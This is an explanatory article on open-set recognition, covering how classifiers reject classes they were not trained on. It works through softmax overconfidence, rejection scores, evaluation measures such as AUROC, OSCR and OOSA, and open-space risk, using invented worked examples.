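# Open-set recognition: how classifiers reject classes they were not trained on

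## What happens when a classifier meets a class it was never taught?

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of building a classifier that names the classes it learned in training and answers "unknown" to everything else. An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs labelled from a fixed list of classes, then assigns every new photograph to a class on that list, even when none of them fits. New photographs often show something that isn't on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people uploading selfies to a food classifier. Similarly, a car's camera picks up objects that nobody thought to label.

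Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the task its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They distinguished classification, where the task is to tell apart a given set of classes, from recognition, where a few known classes must be identified among many more unknown things. A biologist may care about only one species of fish, but the classifier still has to cope with every other object that might appear in front of the camera. It therefore cannot always return the most likely class and must be able to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes it knows.

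Suppose a network trained to recognise airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks is shown a bicycle. The four vehicle classes are known classes, which have labelled examples in training. Bicycle is an unknown class because it appears at test time but was not one of the training classes. This example comes from a common benchmark. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers train on four classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and then test on classes such as bicycle, bee, porcupine and baby from CIFAR-100, a related collection with more classes.

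In closed-set testing, every test image comes from a known class. The usual measure is closed-set accuracy, the share of images the network labels correctly when it has no option to reject. Open-set testing adds images from unknown classes. The network can still confuse a truck with an automobile, but it can also assign a bicycle, an unknown class, to a known vehicle class or reject a truck as unknown.

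### From picture to probabilities

The network passes the photograph through many layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called the feature vector. This list has 128 entries in the small network that much of the OSR literature uses, but this example uses only three. Suppose the first number grows with the evidence for wheels, the second with the evidence for a tall, boxy body and the third with the evidence for wings. Real features seldom have such tidy meanings, and all the numbers in this example are invented. The bicycle has thin wheels, no tall, boxy body and no wings, so its feature vector is (2, 0, 0).

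The last layer has a weight for each feature in each class. Suppose training gives the weights (2, −1, −1) for automobile, (1, 1, −1) for truck, (0.5, 0, 3) for airplane and (−2, 2, 0) for ship. For each class, the layer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products to get a raw output called the logit. For the bicycle, the logits are 4 for automobile, 2 for truck, 1 for airplane and −4 for ship.

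Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{l_j}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the known classes. The bicycle's four exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives 84.4% for automobile, 11.4% for truck, 4.2% for airplane and almost nothing for ship. The network therefore labels the bicycle an automobile with apparent confidence.

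The network is working as designed. The division forces the four probabilities to sum to one, so at least one of them must reach 25% whatever the picture shows. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) states that softmax "by construction cannot return *none of the known classes*". The output also depends only on the gaps between logits, so subtracting 100 from all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 84% is best read as meaning that if this picture shows one of the four vehicles, it is probably an automobile. The network never computed whether the picture shows one of them.

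The exponential in softmax makes the problem worse by turning a small lead in logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) describe the problem geometrically in *Managing the unknown*. An ordinary classifier divides the whole feature space among its known classes, including regions where no training example fell, which is the source of what Scheirer and colleagues call open-space risk. A bicycle is therefore assigned to a known class even if the classifier was never trained on bicycles.

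### Two scores and a threshold

The simplest fix leaves the network unchanged and adds one step. For each image $x$, the classifier computes a rejection score $S(x)$ that should be high for known classes and low for unknown ones. If $S(x)$ is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$, the classifier returns the class with the largest logit. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

Raising the threshold rejects more bicycles but also more trucks, so the right value depends on which mistake is worse. The designer can't tune it on bicycles, because an unknown class has no examples available. The designer can instead hold back some images of known classes and pick a threshold that, say, 95% of their scores exceed. This limits wrongly rejected vehicles to about 5%, but the designer only finds out later how many unknown objects are accepted.

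Two scores serve as baselines throughout the field. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the top probability itself, and the maximum logit score (MLS) is the top logit before softmax:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{c} \, p_c \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_{c} \, l_c$$

For the bicycle, MSP is 0.84 and MLS is 4. Neither score means much alone, so two more pictures are useful for comparison: an ordinary car and a pickup halfway between the automobile and truck classes.

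| Picture | Features | Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Ship | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (4, 1, 0) | 7 | 5 | 2 | −6 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Pickup | (4, 2, 0) | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Bicycle | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 0.84 | 4 |

The car and the bicycle have nearly the same maximum softmax probability (MSP). In both cases the truck logit is two below the automobile logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the car's much higher logits don't raise its MSP. The pickup has the lowest MSP of the three, although it most plainly belongs to the known classes. Any MSP threshold strict enough to reject the bicycle therefore also rejects the pickup. A maximum logit score (MLS) threshold of 5 accepts the car and the pickup and rejects the bicycle.

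Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that classifiers with hundreds of classes spread probability over several similar classes. This lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for an image whose exact class is hard to pin down, even when the image is familiar. They compared MSP with the largest logit by AUROC, the probability that a random known input scores as more known than a random unknown one (50% is chance). The two scores nearly tied on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, at 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for the largest logit. With 365 kinds of scene, many of them similar, MSP averaged 76.0% and the largest logit 85.8%.

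Vaze and colleagues trace the low logits of unknown classes to the length of their feature vectors. They measured this length while training a network on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known and unknown classes started with features of about the same length, but the features of known classes grew substantially more during training. The researchers' explanation is that longer features lower the loss on images the network classifies correctly, while shorter features are safer on uncertain images because a confident wrong answer incurs a large loss. The network tends to treat images of a new class like uncertain ones. Softmax then removes much of this information about length, while MLS keeps it.

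This is a tendency, and exceptions are easy to construct. A bicycle photographed close up, with features (4, 0, 0), would get an automobile logit of 8 and an MSP of 0.98, both higher than the car's. MLS also doesn't always beat MSP. When Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested a classifier of 1,000 object classes on noise in which every pixel is randomly 1 or −1, MSP reached 89% AUROC and MLS only 79%.

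MSP is also useful despite its inflated probabilities, because a threshold only requires known and unknown inputs to score differently. The digit classifier gave random noise 91% confidence, but most real digits scored higher, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for separating the two.

### Torn between two classes, or at home in none

Engineers gave classifiers a way to abstain long before anyone spoke of open sets. In 1957, C. K. Chow of IBM derived the best possible rule for when to abstain, and later analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow was working on machines that read printed characters, where a rejected character went to a second scan or a human inspector. The rule rejects an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below $1 - t$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold.

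The constant $t$ depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection, then $t$ is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Chow proved that no other rule rejects fewer inputs for the same error rate.

Chow's rule looks just like a threshold on MSP, but it doesn't solve the bicycle problem, because its probabilities are shares among the listed classes and the proof assumes that the list is complete. One of Chow's own examples has two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Suppose these classes are automobiles and trucks, both equally common, and the only measurement is length. Automobiles average 4.5 metres and trucks 8.5, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With $t$ at 0.1, the rule rejects vehicles between about 5.95 and 7.05 metres long and accepts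 everything else. It therefore accepts a 1.8-metre bicycle as an automobile, giving it a chance of about seven in a billion of being a truck. For an automobile of average length, that chance is about three in ten thousand, so the rule gives the bicycle a higher probability of being an automobile than it gives the average automobile.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call Chow's kind of abstention ambiguity rejection. It applies where the classes overlap, or where the model is too simple to trace the boundary between them, and more training data will not necessarily help. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike anything in the training data. The pickup might be rejected for ambiguity and the bicycle for novelty. Ambiguity depends on how the probability divides among the known classes, while novelty depends on how rare such an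 input would be under all of them together. For example, hardly any vehicle in either known class is 1.8 metres long. MSP does not distinguish ambiguity from novelty. MLS separates them somewhat better, as long as the logits are in fact low for unfamiliar inputs.

### Why not add a class called "other"?

One way to give a softmax classifier an option for "none of these" is to collect pictures of other things, label them all "other", and train a network with five outputs. Object detectors routinely do this with a background class, and it helps, but the hard part is collecting the pictures.

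Suppose the designer trains the "other" class on dogs, trees and furniture. None of them has wheels, so training gives "other" a negative weight on the wheel feature, perhaps −1. The bicycle's logit for "other" is then −2, against 4 for automobile, and the classifier still gives automobile 84%. Adding bicycles to the training examples for "other" would fix the error for bicycles but not for wheelchairs, prams and shopping trolleys. Scheirer and colleagues quote a line adapted from Tolstoy: "each negative example is negative in its own way". Even millions of negative examples carry the bias of whoever chose them.

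Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on the ten handwritten digits, with handwritten Latin letters as the negatives, and then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of these landed in the region the network had learned to use for letters, but many others landed among the digits, some with high probability for a particular digit. The method assumes that whatever separates the collected negatives from the known classes will also separate everything else from them. That was only partly true here, even though letters and Devanagari characters are both pen strokes on a plain background.

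Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider literature. Detectors trained on collected outliers generally do much better than those that aren't, but the size of the gain depends on how closely those outliers are related to the ones that appear later. An "other" class is worth having when the likely unfamiliar classes are known in advance, but it still needs a rejection score for the rest.

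### New classes and new appearances

The bicycle is an example of semantic shift, a change in which classes appear. Inputs can also differ from the training set through covariate shift, a change in how they look while their classes stay the same, as when a network trained on sunny streets is shown an automobile in thick fog. The two shifts can occur together, as with a bicycle in fog.

In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Their example is a dog in a raincoat, when the dogs in training sat on grass. They describe semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, as when a classifier of dogs and cats is shown a fox. Yang and colleagues instead describe it as a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels.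 The two formulas are not equivalent, but both are meant to cover the arrival of a new class.

OSR requires a classifier to correctly label every input from a known class and reject every input from an unknown one. Rejecting the foggy automobile is therefore a mistake in OSR, because automobile is a known class. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires flagging inputs from a different distribution than the training data, whatever the difference is, although Yang and colleagues note that most work under that name also looks for new classes.

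## How is success at rejection measured?

Researchers usually evaluate open-set recognition by training a network on some of the classes in a labelled dataset, then testing it on images from all the classes. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, of which six serve as known and four as unknown. Two other tests use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and take either 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, supplies 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

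The result depends on which classes the researchers hide during training. A network trained on trucks will probably be worse at rejecting automobiles than frogs. Researchers therefore repeat the test on five splits of the classes into known and unknown, and average the results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) do the same in *OpenOOD*, a code library for comparing methods. Known and unknown images come from one dataset or two closely related ones, so a method can't score well just by detecting a change of camera or background.

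### Ten pictures, two systems

Suppose two systems, A and B, are trained on the four vehicle classes. For each of ten test pictures, both systems give the same rejection score. They differ only in the labels they assign to some of the pictures. All the numbers are invented.

| Picture | True class | Score | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freighter | ship | 10 | ship | airplane (wrong) |
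| Lorry | truck | 9 | truck | automobile (wrong) |
| Airliner | airplane | 8 | airplane | airplane |
| Bicycle | unknown | 7 | automobile | automobile |
| Sedan | automobile | 6 | automobile | automobile |
| Fire engine | truck | 5 | automobile (wrong) | truck |
| Bee | unknown | 4 | airplane | airplane |
| Ferry | ship | 3 | truck (wrong) | ship |
| Porcupine | unknown | 2 | truck | truck |
| Baby | unknown | 1 | ship | ship |

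Each system mislabels two of the six known pictures, so both have a closed-set accuracy of 67%.

AUROC is the share of known-unknown pairs in which the known picture scores higher. There are 24 pairs here. The freighter, lorry and airliner outscore all four unknown pictures, the sedan and fire engine outscore three each, and the ferry outscores two, so AUROC is 20 out of 24, or 83%. It also equals the area under the curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold falls. A and B have the same AUROC because it doesn't depend on class labels.

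The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is measured at one point on that curve. It is the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. With only six known pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, which requires a threshold of 3. That threshold also admits the bicycle and the bee, so FPR95 is 50% for both systems.

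To bring the labels in, Dhamija and colleagues adapted a curve from face recognition and called it the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At each threshold $\theta$ it uses two numbers:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the right label and } S(x) \ge \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } S(x) \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

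CCR is the correct classification rate and FPR the false positive rate. Three thresholds are enough to separate the two systems:

| Threshold | FPR | CCR of A | CCR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The area under the whole curve is 62.5% for A and 50% for B. System A makes its mistakes on low-scoring pictures, so a stricter threshold removes them. System B makes its mistakes on the two highest-scoring pictures, and no threshold can remove those without rejecting everything else. AUROC and closed-set accuracy don't show this difference, even when reported together.

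In *OpenAUC*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that, like AUROC, compares pairs of known and unknown inputs. A pair counts only if the known input scores higher than the unknown one and the classifier labels it correctly. A gets 15 of the 24 pairs and B gets 12, again 62.5% and 50%. When no two scores tie, this fraction equals the area under the OSCR curve.

The area under a curve averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In the experiment by Dhamija and colleagues with digits and Devanagari characters, a plain classifier labelled 90% of the digits correctly at an FPR of 10%, and a classifier with an extra class for letters labelled 93% correctly. At an FPR of 1%, the plain classifier fell to 8% and the other to 75%. The choice between them therefore matters little if a user can tolerate accepting one unknown input in ten, but the plain classifier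 is unusable if the limit is one in a hundred.

Some recent papers therefore report several points of the curve alongside the areas. In one result from *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), AUROC is 94.7% and the system labels 97.0% of known inputs correctly when it rejects nothing. CCR falls to 85.3% at an FPR of 10%, 64.6% at 1% and 33.6% at 0.01%. The last figure has a margin of ±15.3 points, probably because so strict a threshold depends on a handful of unknown images. Averages over classes have a similar weakness, since a method can have high overall accuracy and still fail on rare or difficult known classes, as *GHOST* (2025) points out.

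### Accuracy and the F-measure

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, misleads when unknown inputs far outnumber known ones. Scheirer and colleagues imagined a detector for a single class that finds 1 of 100 positive examples and correctly turns down all 100,000 negative ones. It is 99.9% accurate, although it almost always answers no. They preferred the F-measure, which combines precision and recall:

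$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are actually positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector accepts. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so a detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 1% has an F-measure of about 2%.

With several known classes, researchers either pool the counts or compute F for each class and average the results. Pooling the ten pictures at a threshold of 5 gives an F of 67% for A and 50% for B. At a threshold of 3 both get 57%, so the comparison depends on the threshold.

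Wang and colleagues criticize the F-measure because good labelling of known inputs can make up for poor rejection of unknown ones. Suppose a classifier never rejects an input. If it labels 900 known inputs correctly and accepts 100 unknown ones, its precision is 90% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F-measure of about 95%.

### How open is a test?

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is:

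$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes used in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number that appear in the test and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number of target classes. Target classes are the ones the system has to identify, which in the standard splits are the known classes. With six known classes out of ten, openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. With 20 out of 200, it is $1 - \sqrt{40/220}$, or about 57%. The split with four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 has the highest openness, at about 63%. A test with no unknown classes has an openness of 0, and the square root makes openness rise more slowly towards 100% as unknown classes are added.

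Openness can be negative under this formula when the system trains on classes that it doesn't have to identify. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) gives an example with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, where openness is about −5%. The paper replaces the target classes in the formula with the training classes, which raises openness to 11%. The two versions agree on the standard splits.

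The larger problem is that openness depends only on the number of classes. Replacing bicycles with automobiles among the unknown classes can make a test much harder without changing its openness. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues used MSP as the score to test a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes against two collections of unknown images. One had 110 classes of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and the other had 64 classes from NINCO, a collection whose makers checked every image for stray ImageNet objects. The iNaturalist test was more open (2.6% against 1.6%) but easier, with an AUROC of 92% against 83%.

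Openness is more informative when nothing else changes. Scheirer and colleagues kept the test images fixed and cut the number of negative classes in training from 30 to 3, which raised openness from 42% to 82%. The F-measure fell for all three kinds of classifier they tried.

### Choosing a threshold without unknown examples

AUROC, OSCR and OpenAUC let researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold, but a working system needs one. Designers usually set it using held-back images of known classes, as with the vehicle classifier. If a designer has 1,000 of these images, setting the threshold at the 51st-lowest score accepts 950 of them. The network must not have trained on these images, because networks tend to give their training images higher scores, and a threshold based on those scores would reject too many new images.

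To estimate how many unknown inputs a system will accept, a designer needs examples that stand in for the unknowns. One option is to hide a few of the known classes, train on the others and see which threshold best separates the hidden classes from the rest. Another is to collect images of unrelated classes. Either way, how well the threshold works in use depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the unknown inputs the system later receives.

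Setting the threshold at a round number can give poor decisions even when the score ranks clips well. In *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) tested systems that learn five human actions from a few video clips of each, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. On clips from UCF101, a standard collection of action videos, a system called STRM that used MSP reached an AUROC of 86.8%, but its accept-or-reject decisions were right only 51.2% of the time because the threshold was in the wrong place. Accepting every clip would have scored 50%.

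### How common are unknown inputs?

Even a well-placed threshold gives very different results in different settings. For example, a system might receive 10,000 inputs and accept 95% of the known ones and 10% of the unknown ones. This example ignores mistakes between known classes.

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Known accepted | Unknown accepted | Accepted inputs that are known | Rejected inputs that are unknown |
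|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,405 | 10 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 950 | 900 | 51% | 99% |

The system is the same in every row. Its AUROC, FPR and OSCR curve also stay the same because they use rates calculated separately for known and unknown inputs. Precision changes because it counts both groups together, so it depends on their proportions. When unknown inputs are rare, most rejections are false alarms, and an operator who checks them will mostly find ordinary cars and trucks. When unknown inputs make up nine tenths of the stream, about half of the inputs the system accepts are from classes it wasn't trained on. A benchmark with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs doesn't represent either situation.

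### Accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance

Cruz and colleagues argue that AUROC, the area under OSCR and OpenAUC do not give an engineer a threshold to use. Wang and colleagues had listed four conditions for a good open-set measure, one of which was that it should not depend on a threshold. Cruz and colleagues accept the other three but reverse this one, arguing that a good measure should identify a threshold that will work on unknown classes not yet encountered.

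Their own measure, operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), starts from a weighted average of correct labels and correct rejections:

$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \cdot \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1 - \alpha)\,(1 - \text{FPR}(\theta))$$

The weight $\alpha$ is normally the share of known inputs in the test, which makes OSA the share of correct decisions. System A gets at most 7 of the ten pictures right, for example at a threshold of 8, and system B gets at most 6. Choosing the threshold on the test pictures would be cheating, so OOSA uses the threshold that maximises OSA on held-back known images and surrogate unknowns, then applies it to a test with different unknown images.

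In their main experiment, Cruz and colleagues set the threshold using 10,000 known images and about 9,800 surrogate unknowns from the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a test whose unknown classes resemble ImageNet's. They then tested that threshold on seven other collections of unknown images. With Hiera, one of the study's two main networks, MSP scored between 74% and 82% and beat MLS on all seven. PostMax, their own method, which divides the top logit by the length of the feature vector, scored between 74% and 86%.

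OOSA sometimes reverses the ranking of methods given by other measures. With photographs of places as the unknown inputs, a score called Nearest Neighbor Guidance, which compares an input's features with those of training images, had a higher AUROC than MSP (85% against 83%) and a slightly larger area under OSCR, but a lower OOSA (74.5% against 75.4%). The OOSA gap was wider when Cruz and colleagues used the easier half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as surrogates and tested on the harder half. PostMax ranked the images better than MSP, with an AUROC of 77% against 73%, but its OOSA was 63% against 67%. Thresholds tuned on easy unknowns were presumably too lenient for hard ones, and this affected PostMax more.

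OOSA also depends on how common unknown inputs are. One of the seven tests had 50,000 unknown images and 10,000 known ones, so a system that rejected everything would score 83% on it, more than PostMax's 82%. In the study's supplement, Cruz and colleagues chose thresholds with different values of $\alpha$. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.17 to favour rejection, average OOSA fell from 76% to 53% for MSP and from 71% to 53% for MLS. Rejecting every input in all seven tests would also average 53%, so those thresholds had apparently rejected nearly everything.

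*COSTARR* (2025) nevertheless uses OOSA as its main measure because it predicts a working threshold, and also reports OSCR and AUROC. This combination seems sensible because OSCR describes the score itself, while OOSA also depends on one guess about what the unknown inputs will look like and how many there will be.

### Which decisions are likely to be wrong?

All of these measures describe performance over a whole test, but an operator who can check only a few decisions by hand needs to know which ones to check. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) estimates how likely each of the system's decisions is to be wrong, without changing the decisions.

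A system can err by accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known input under the wrong label. Which of these errors are possible depends on whether it accepts or rejects the input. Suppose a model gives a bicycle a 30% probability of being unknown, 60% of being an automobile and 10% of being some other known vehicle. If the system accepts it as an automobile, the risk of error is 30% plus 10%, or 40%. If the system rejects it, the risk is 60% plus 10%, or 70%. This extends Chow's idea of rejecting risky answers by treating "unknown" as an answer that can also be wrong.

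The probabilities depend on how common the model assumes unknown inputs to be. The "mixed prior" of the title splits the initial probability between a list of known classes and a continuous range of possible unknown ones. Erlygin and colleagues assigned half to the unknown classes in every experiment. If a picture's features are twice as likely under the known classes as under the unknown ones, this even split gives the picture a 33% probability of being unknown. If nine inputs in ten were actually unknown, the correct probability would be 82%.

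A blurred photograph of a known face can produce features far from those of every known face, so the model rejects it with high confidence. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the same failure for oddly phrased text. The mixed-prior method therefore adds a penalty for rejected inputs whose features are too vague to suggest any particular unknown identity. The final score is a weighted sum of this penalty and the three error risks, with weights tuned on labeled validation data.

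To test the score, Erlygin and colleagues removed the most doubtful decisions first and tracked the F-measure of those that remained. They summarised the result as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if all the errors are removed first, 0 if the order is no better than random and negative if it is worse. They used nine benchmarks covering faces, whales, voices and text, and compared their method mainly with HolUE, an earlier method that two of them developed.

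The new score was best or tied for best at all 12 settings on images and audio. On the face benchmark IJB-C, with a system that accepts 20% of unknown faces, it reached 0.91, against 0.73 for HolUE. Across the nine benchmarks, its lead over HolUE was statistically clear on five and uncertain on three. HolUE did better on Yahoo Answers, which sorts questions by topic, reaching 0.77 against 0.66 with a system that accepts 10% of unknown questions. Nearly all the errors there were questions from known topics that the system had rejected.

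Most of the gain came from tuning the weights. On that IJB-C test, the ratio was 0.31 with equal weights and 0.90 with tuned weights but no penalty for vague rejections. The method therefore relies on validation data with a mix of errors similar to the one that occurs in use. Erlygin and colleagues did not test what happens if the set of known classes, or how much each type of error matters, changes after tuning.

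## How far from its training data may a classifier still give a label?

A classifier has evidence for a label only near its training examples. Scheirer and colleagues called the regions of feature space far from those examples "open space", and they based their definition of open-set recognition on the parts of it that a classifier still labels.

Their main example was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a plane, placed to leave the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on either side. An SVM trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels everything on one side of its plane "dog", and that side, called a half-space, goes on forever. A raccoon that lands far beyond the dogs, on the side away from the birds and frogs, is therefore also labeled "dog", even though no training example is near it. The wide gap is useful between the classes,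 where there are examples on both sides, but there are no examples beyond the dogs to place another boundary against.

### Open-space risk of a truck detector

With no evidence in open space, Scheirer and colleagues argued, all labels there are equally likely, so the risk should grow with the amount of open space that gets a known label. They expressed it as a ratio:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

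The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the training examples and plenty of space around them, and $O$ is the open space inside that ball. The ratio is the share of the labelled volume that lies in open space.

A hypothetical detector recognises trucks by length alone. The lengths of its training trucks are closely spaced between 7 and 10 metres. Open space starts half a metre from the nearest training length, so it includes everything below 6.5 metres and above 10.5 metres. A linear classifier puts a single boundary at 6.5 metres and labels anything longer a truck, including a 200-metre train. The table compares this classifier with two detectors that also have an upper limit, first when the "ball" covers lengths up to 50 metres and then up to 500.

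| Lengths labelled "truck" | Labelled, up to 50 m | Of which open | Risk, up to 50 m | Risk, up to 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6.5 m | 43.5 m | 39.5 m | 91% | 99% |
| 6.5 to 11.5 m | 5 m | 1 m | 20% | 20% |
| 6.5 to 10.5 m | 4 m | 0 m | 0% | 0% |

The risk of the linear detector approaches 100% as the ball grows. With an upper limit, the size of the ball stops mattering.

Low open-space risk is easy to get by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues balanced it against $R_E$, the error on the training data. Open-set recognition then means finding the classifier with the lowest open-set risk:

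$$\arg\min_{f} \; \big\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \big\}$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much training errors count towards open-set risk. Suppose another detector accepts nothing longer than 9 metres. It has no open-space risk but misses a third of the training trucks, if their lengths are evenly spread, so its open-set risk is $\lambda_r/3$. The detector that accepts 6.5 to 11.5 metres misses none and has an open-set risk of 0.2. The detector with the 9-metre limit therefore has the lower risk if $\lambda_r$ is below 0.6.

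A detector that accepts only what lies within a millimetre of a training truck minimises the formula, with no open-space risk and no training error, yet it rejects nearly every new truck. The minimum is therefore useful only if the designer restricts which functions $f$ are allowed. Scheirer and colleagues allowed only one simple shape.

### The 1-vs-set machine

The 1-vs-set machine starts from an ordinary linear SVM and adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's own, on the far side of the class. It assigns an input to the class if the input falls in the slab between the two planes.

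Training begins with a slab that just contains the positive examples. The algorithm then moves each plane in or out, one training example at a time, for as long as this lowers the total risk. It never computes the ratio of volumes, which can be intractable. Instead, it uses the width of the slab, $w$, and the width needed to hold all the positive examples, $w_+$:

$$\frac{w}{w_+} + \frac{w_+}{w}$$

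The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when the two widths are equal, and rises to 2.5 when either is twice the other. Two further terms let the user set how much the space next to each plane matters, and minimising the training error moves the planes inwards when negative examples fall inside the slab.

Scheirer and colleagues trained the machine on 70 images of one class and 14 images from each of five others, then tested it on 30 images of the first class and 435 from 87 other classes. They repeated this for 88 classes and also ran a harder version with 212. Across both versions and two kinds of image features, the machine's F-measure was significantly higher than the corresponding linear SVM's in all but one comparison.

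The second plane fully limits the truck detector because length is its only feature. If height were added as a second feature and the planes still limited only length, the slab would hold everything between 6.5 and 10.5 metres long, however tall. A factory chimney 8 metres across and 100 metres high would count as a truck. Two parallel planes limit a slab in only one direction, and one set of image features in the experiments had 3,780 dimensions.

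Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless put the slab's open-space risk at zero, citing a theorem that a slab's share of a ball falls to zero as the ball grows. But that share is a fraction of the whole ball's volume, whereas their risk ratio divides by the labelled volume. In a disc of radius 100 with all the training data within 5 of its centre, a strip of width 2 through the middle covers only 1.3% of the disc, but about 95% of the strip is open space. A half-plane with its edge through the centre covers 50% of the disc, and 99.75% of the area it covers is open space. As the disc grows, the strip's share of it falls to zero, but the open share of the strip rises to 100%. The second plane removes most of the wrongly labelled space but leaves an infinite amount, as Geng and Chen (2018) also point out in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*.

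### Membership that fades with distance

To limit the region in every direction, the classifier can use distance from the training examples themselves. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, called this a compact abating probability (CAP) model. "Abating" means that the probability of belonging to a class falls as an input moves away from the known data, and "compact" means that it reaches zero at a finite distance. In its simplest form:

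$$M(x) = \begin{cases} A(d(x)) & \text{if } d(x) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example of the class, $A$ is a decreasing function and $\tau$ is the cut-off radius. Suppose membership halves with every metre, the cut-off is 3 metres and the longest training truck is 10 metres. A 12-metre vehicle then scores 0.25, and a 14-metre one scores 0 because it is beyond the cut-off. If the detector requires at least 0.5, it accepts nothing longer than 11 metres. When height is also a feature, the chimney is more than 90 metres from any truck and scores 0.

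The accepted region is now a set of balls around the training examples, and its volume is finite. Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* extended the proof to classifiers that add up such decreasing functions over many examples and apply a threshold to the total. With $N$ examples, the total is at most $N$ times the largest term, so it falls below any positive threshold once the input is far enough from all of them. Scheirer, Jain and Boult used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to determine how fast membership should fall.

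### A support vector machine with a bounded region

An SVM can also use a sum of this kind in place of a flat plane. With the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} y_i \alpha_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

and accepts $x$ if the result is positive. Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 and a weight $\alpha_i$ that the SVM learns, $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades, and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

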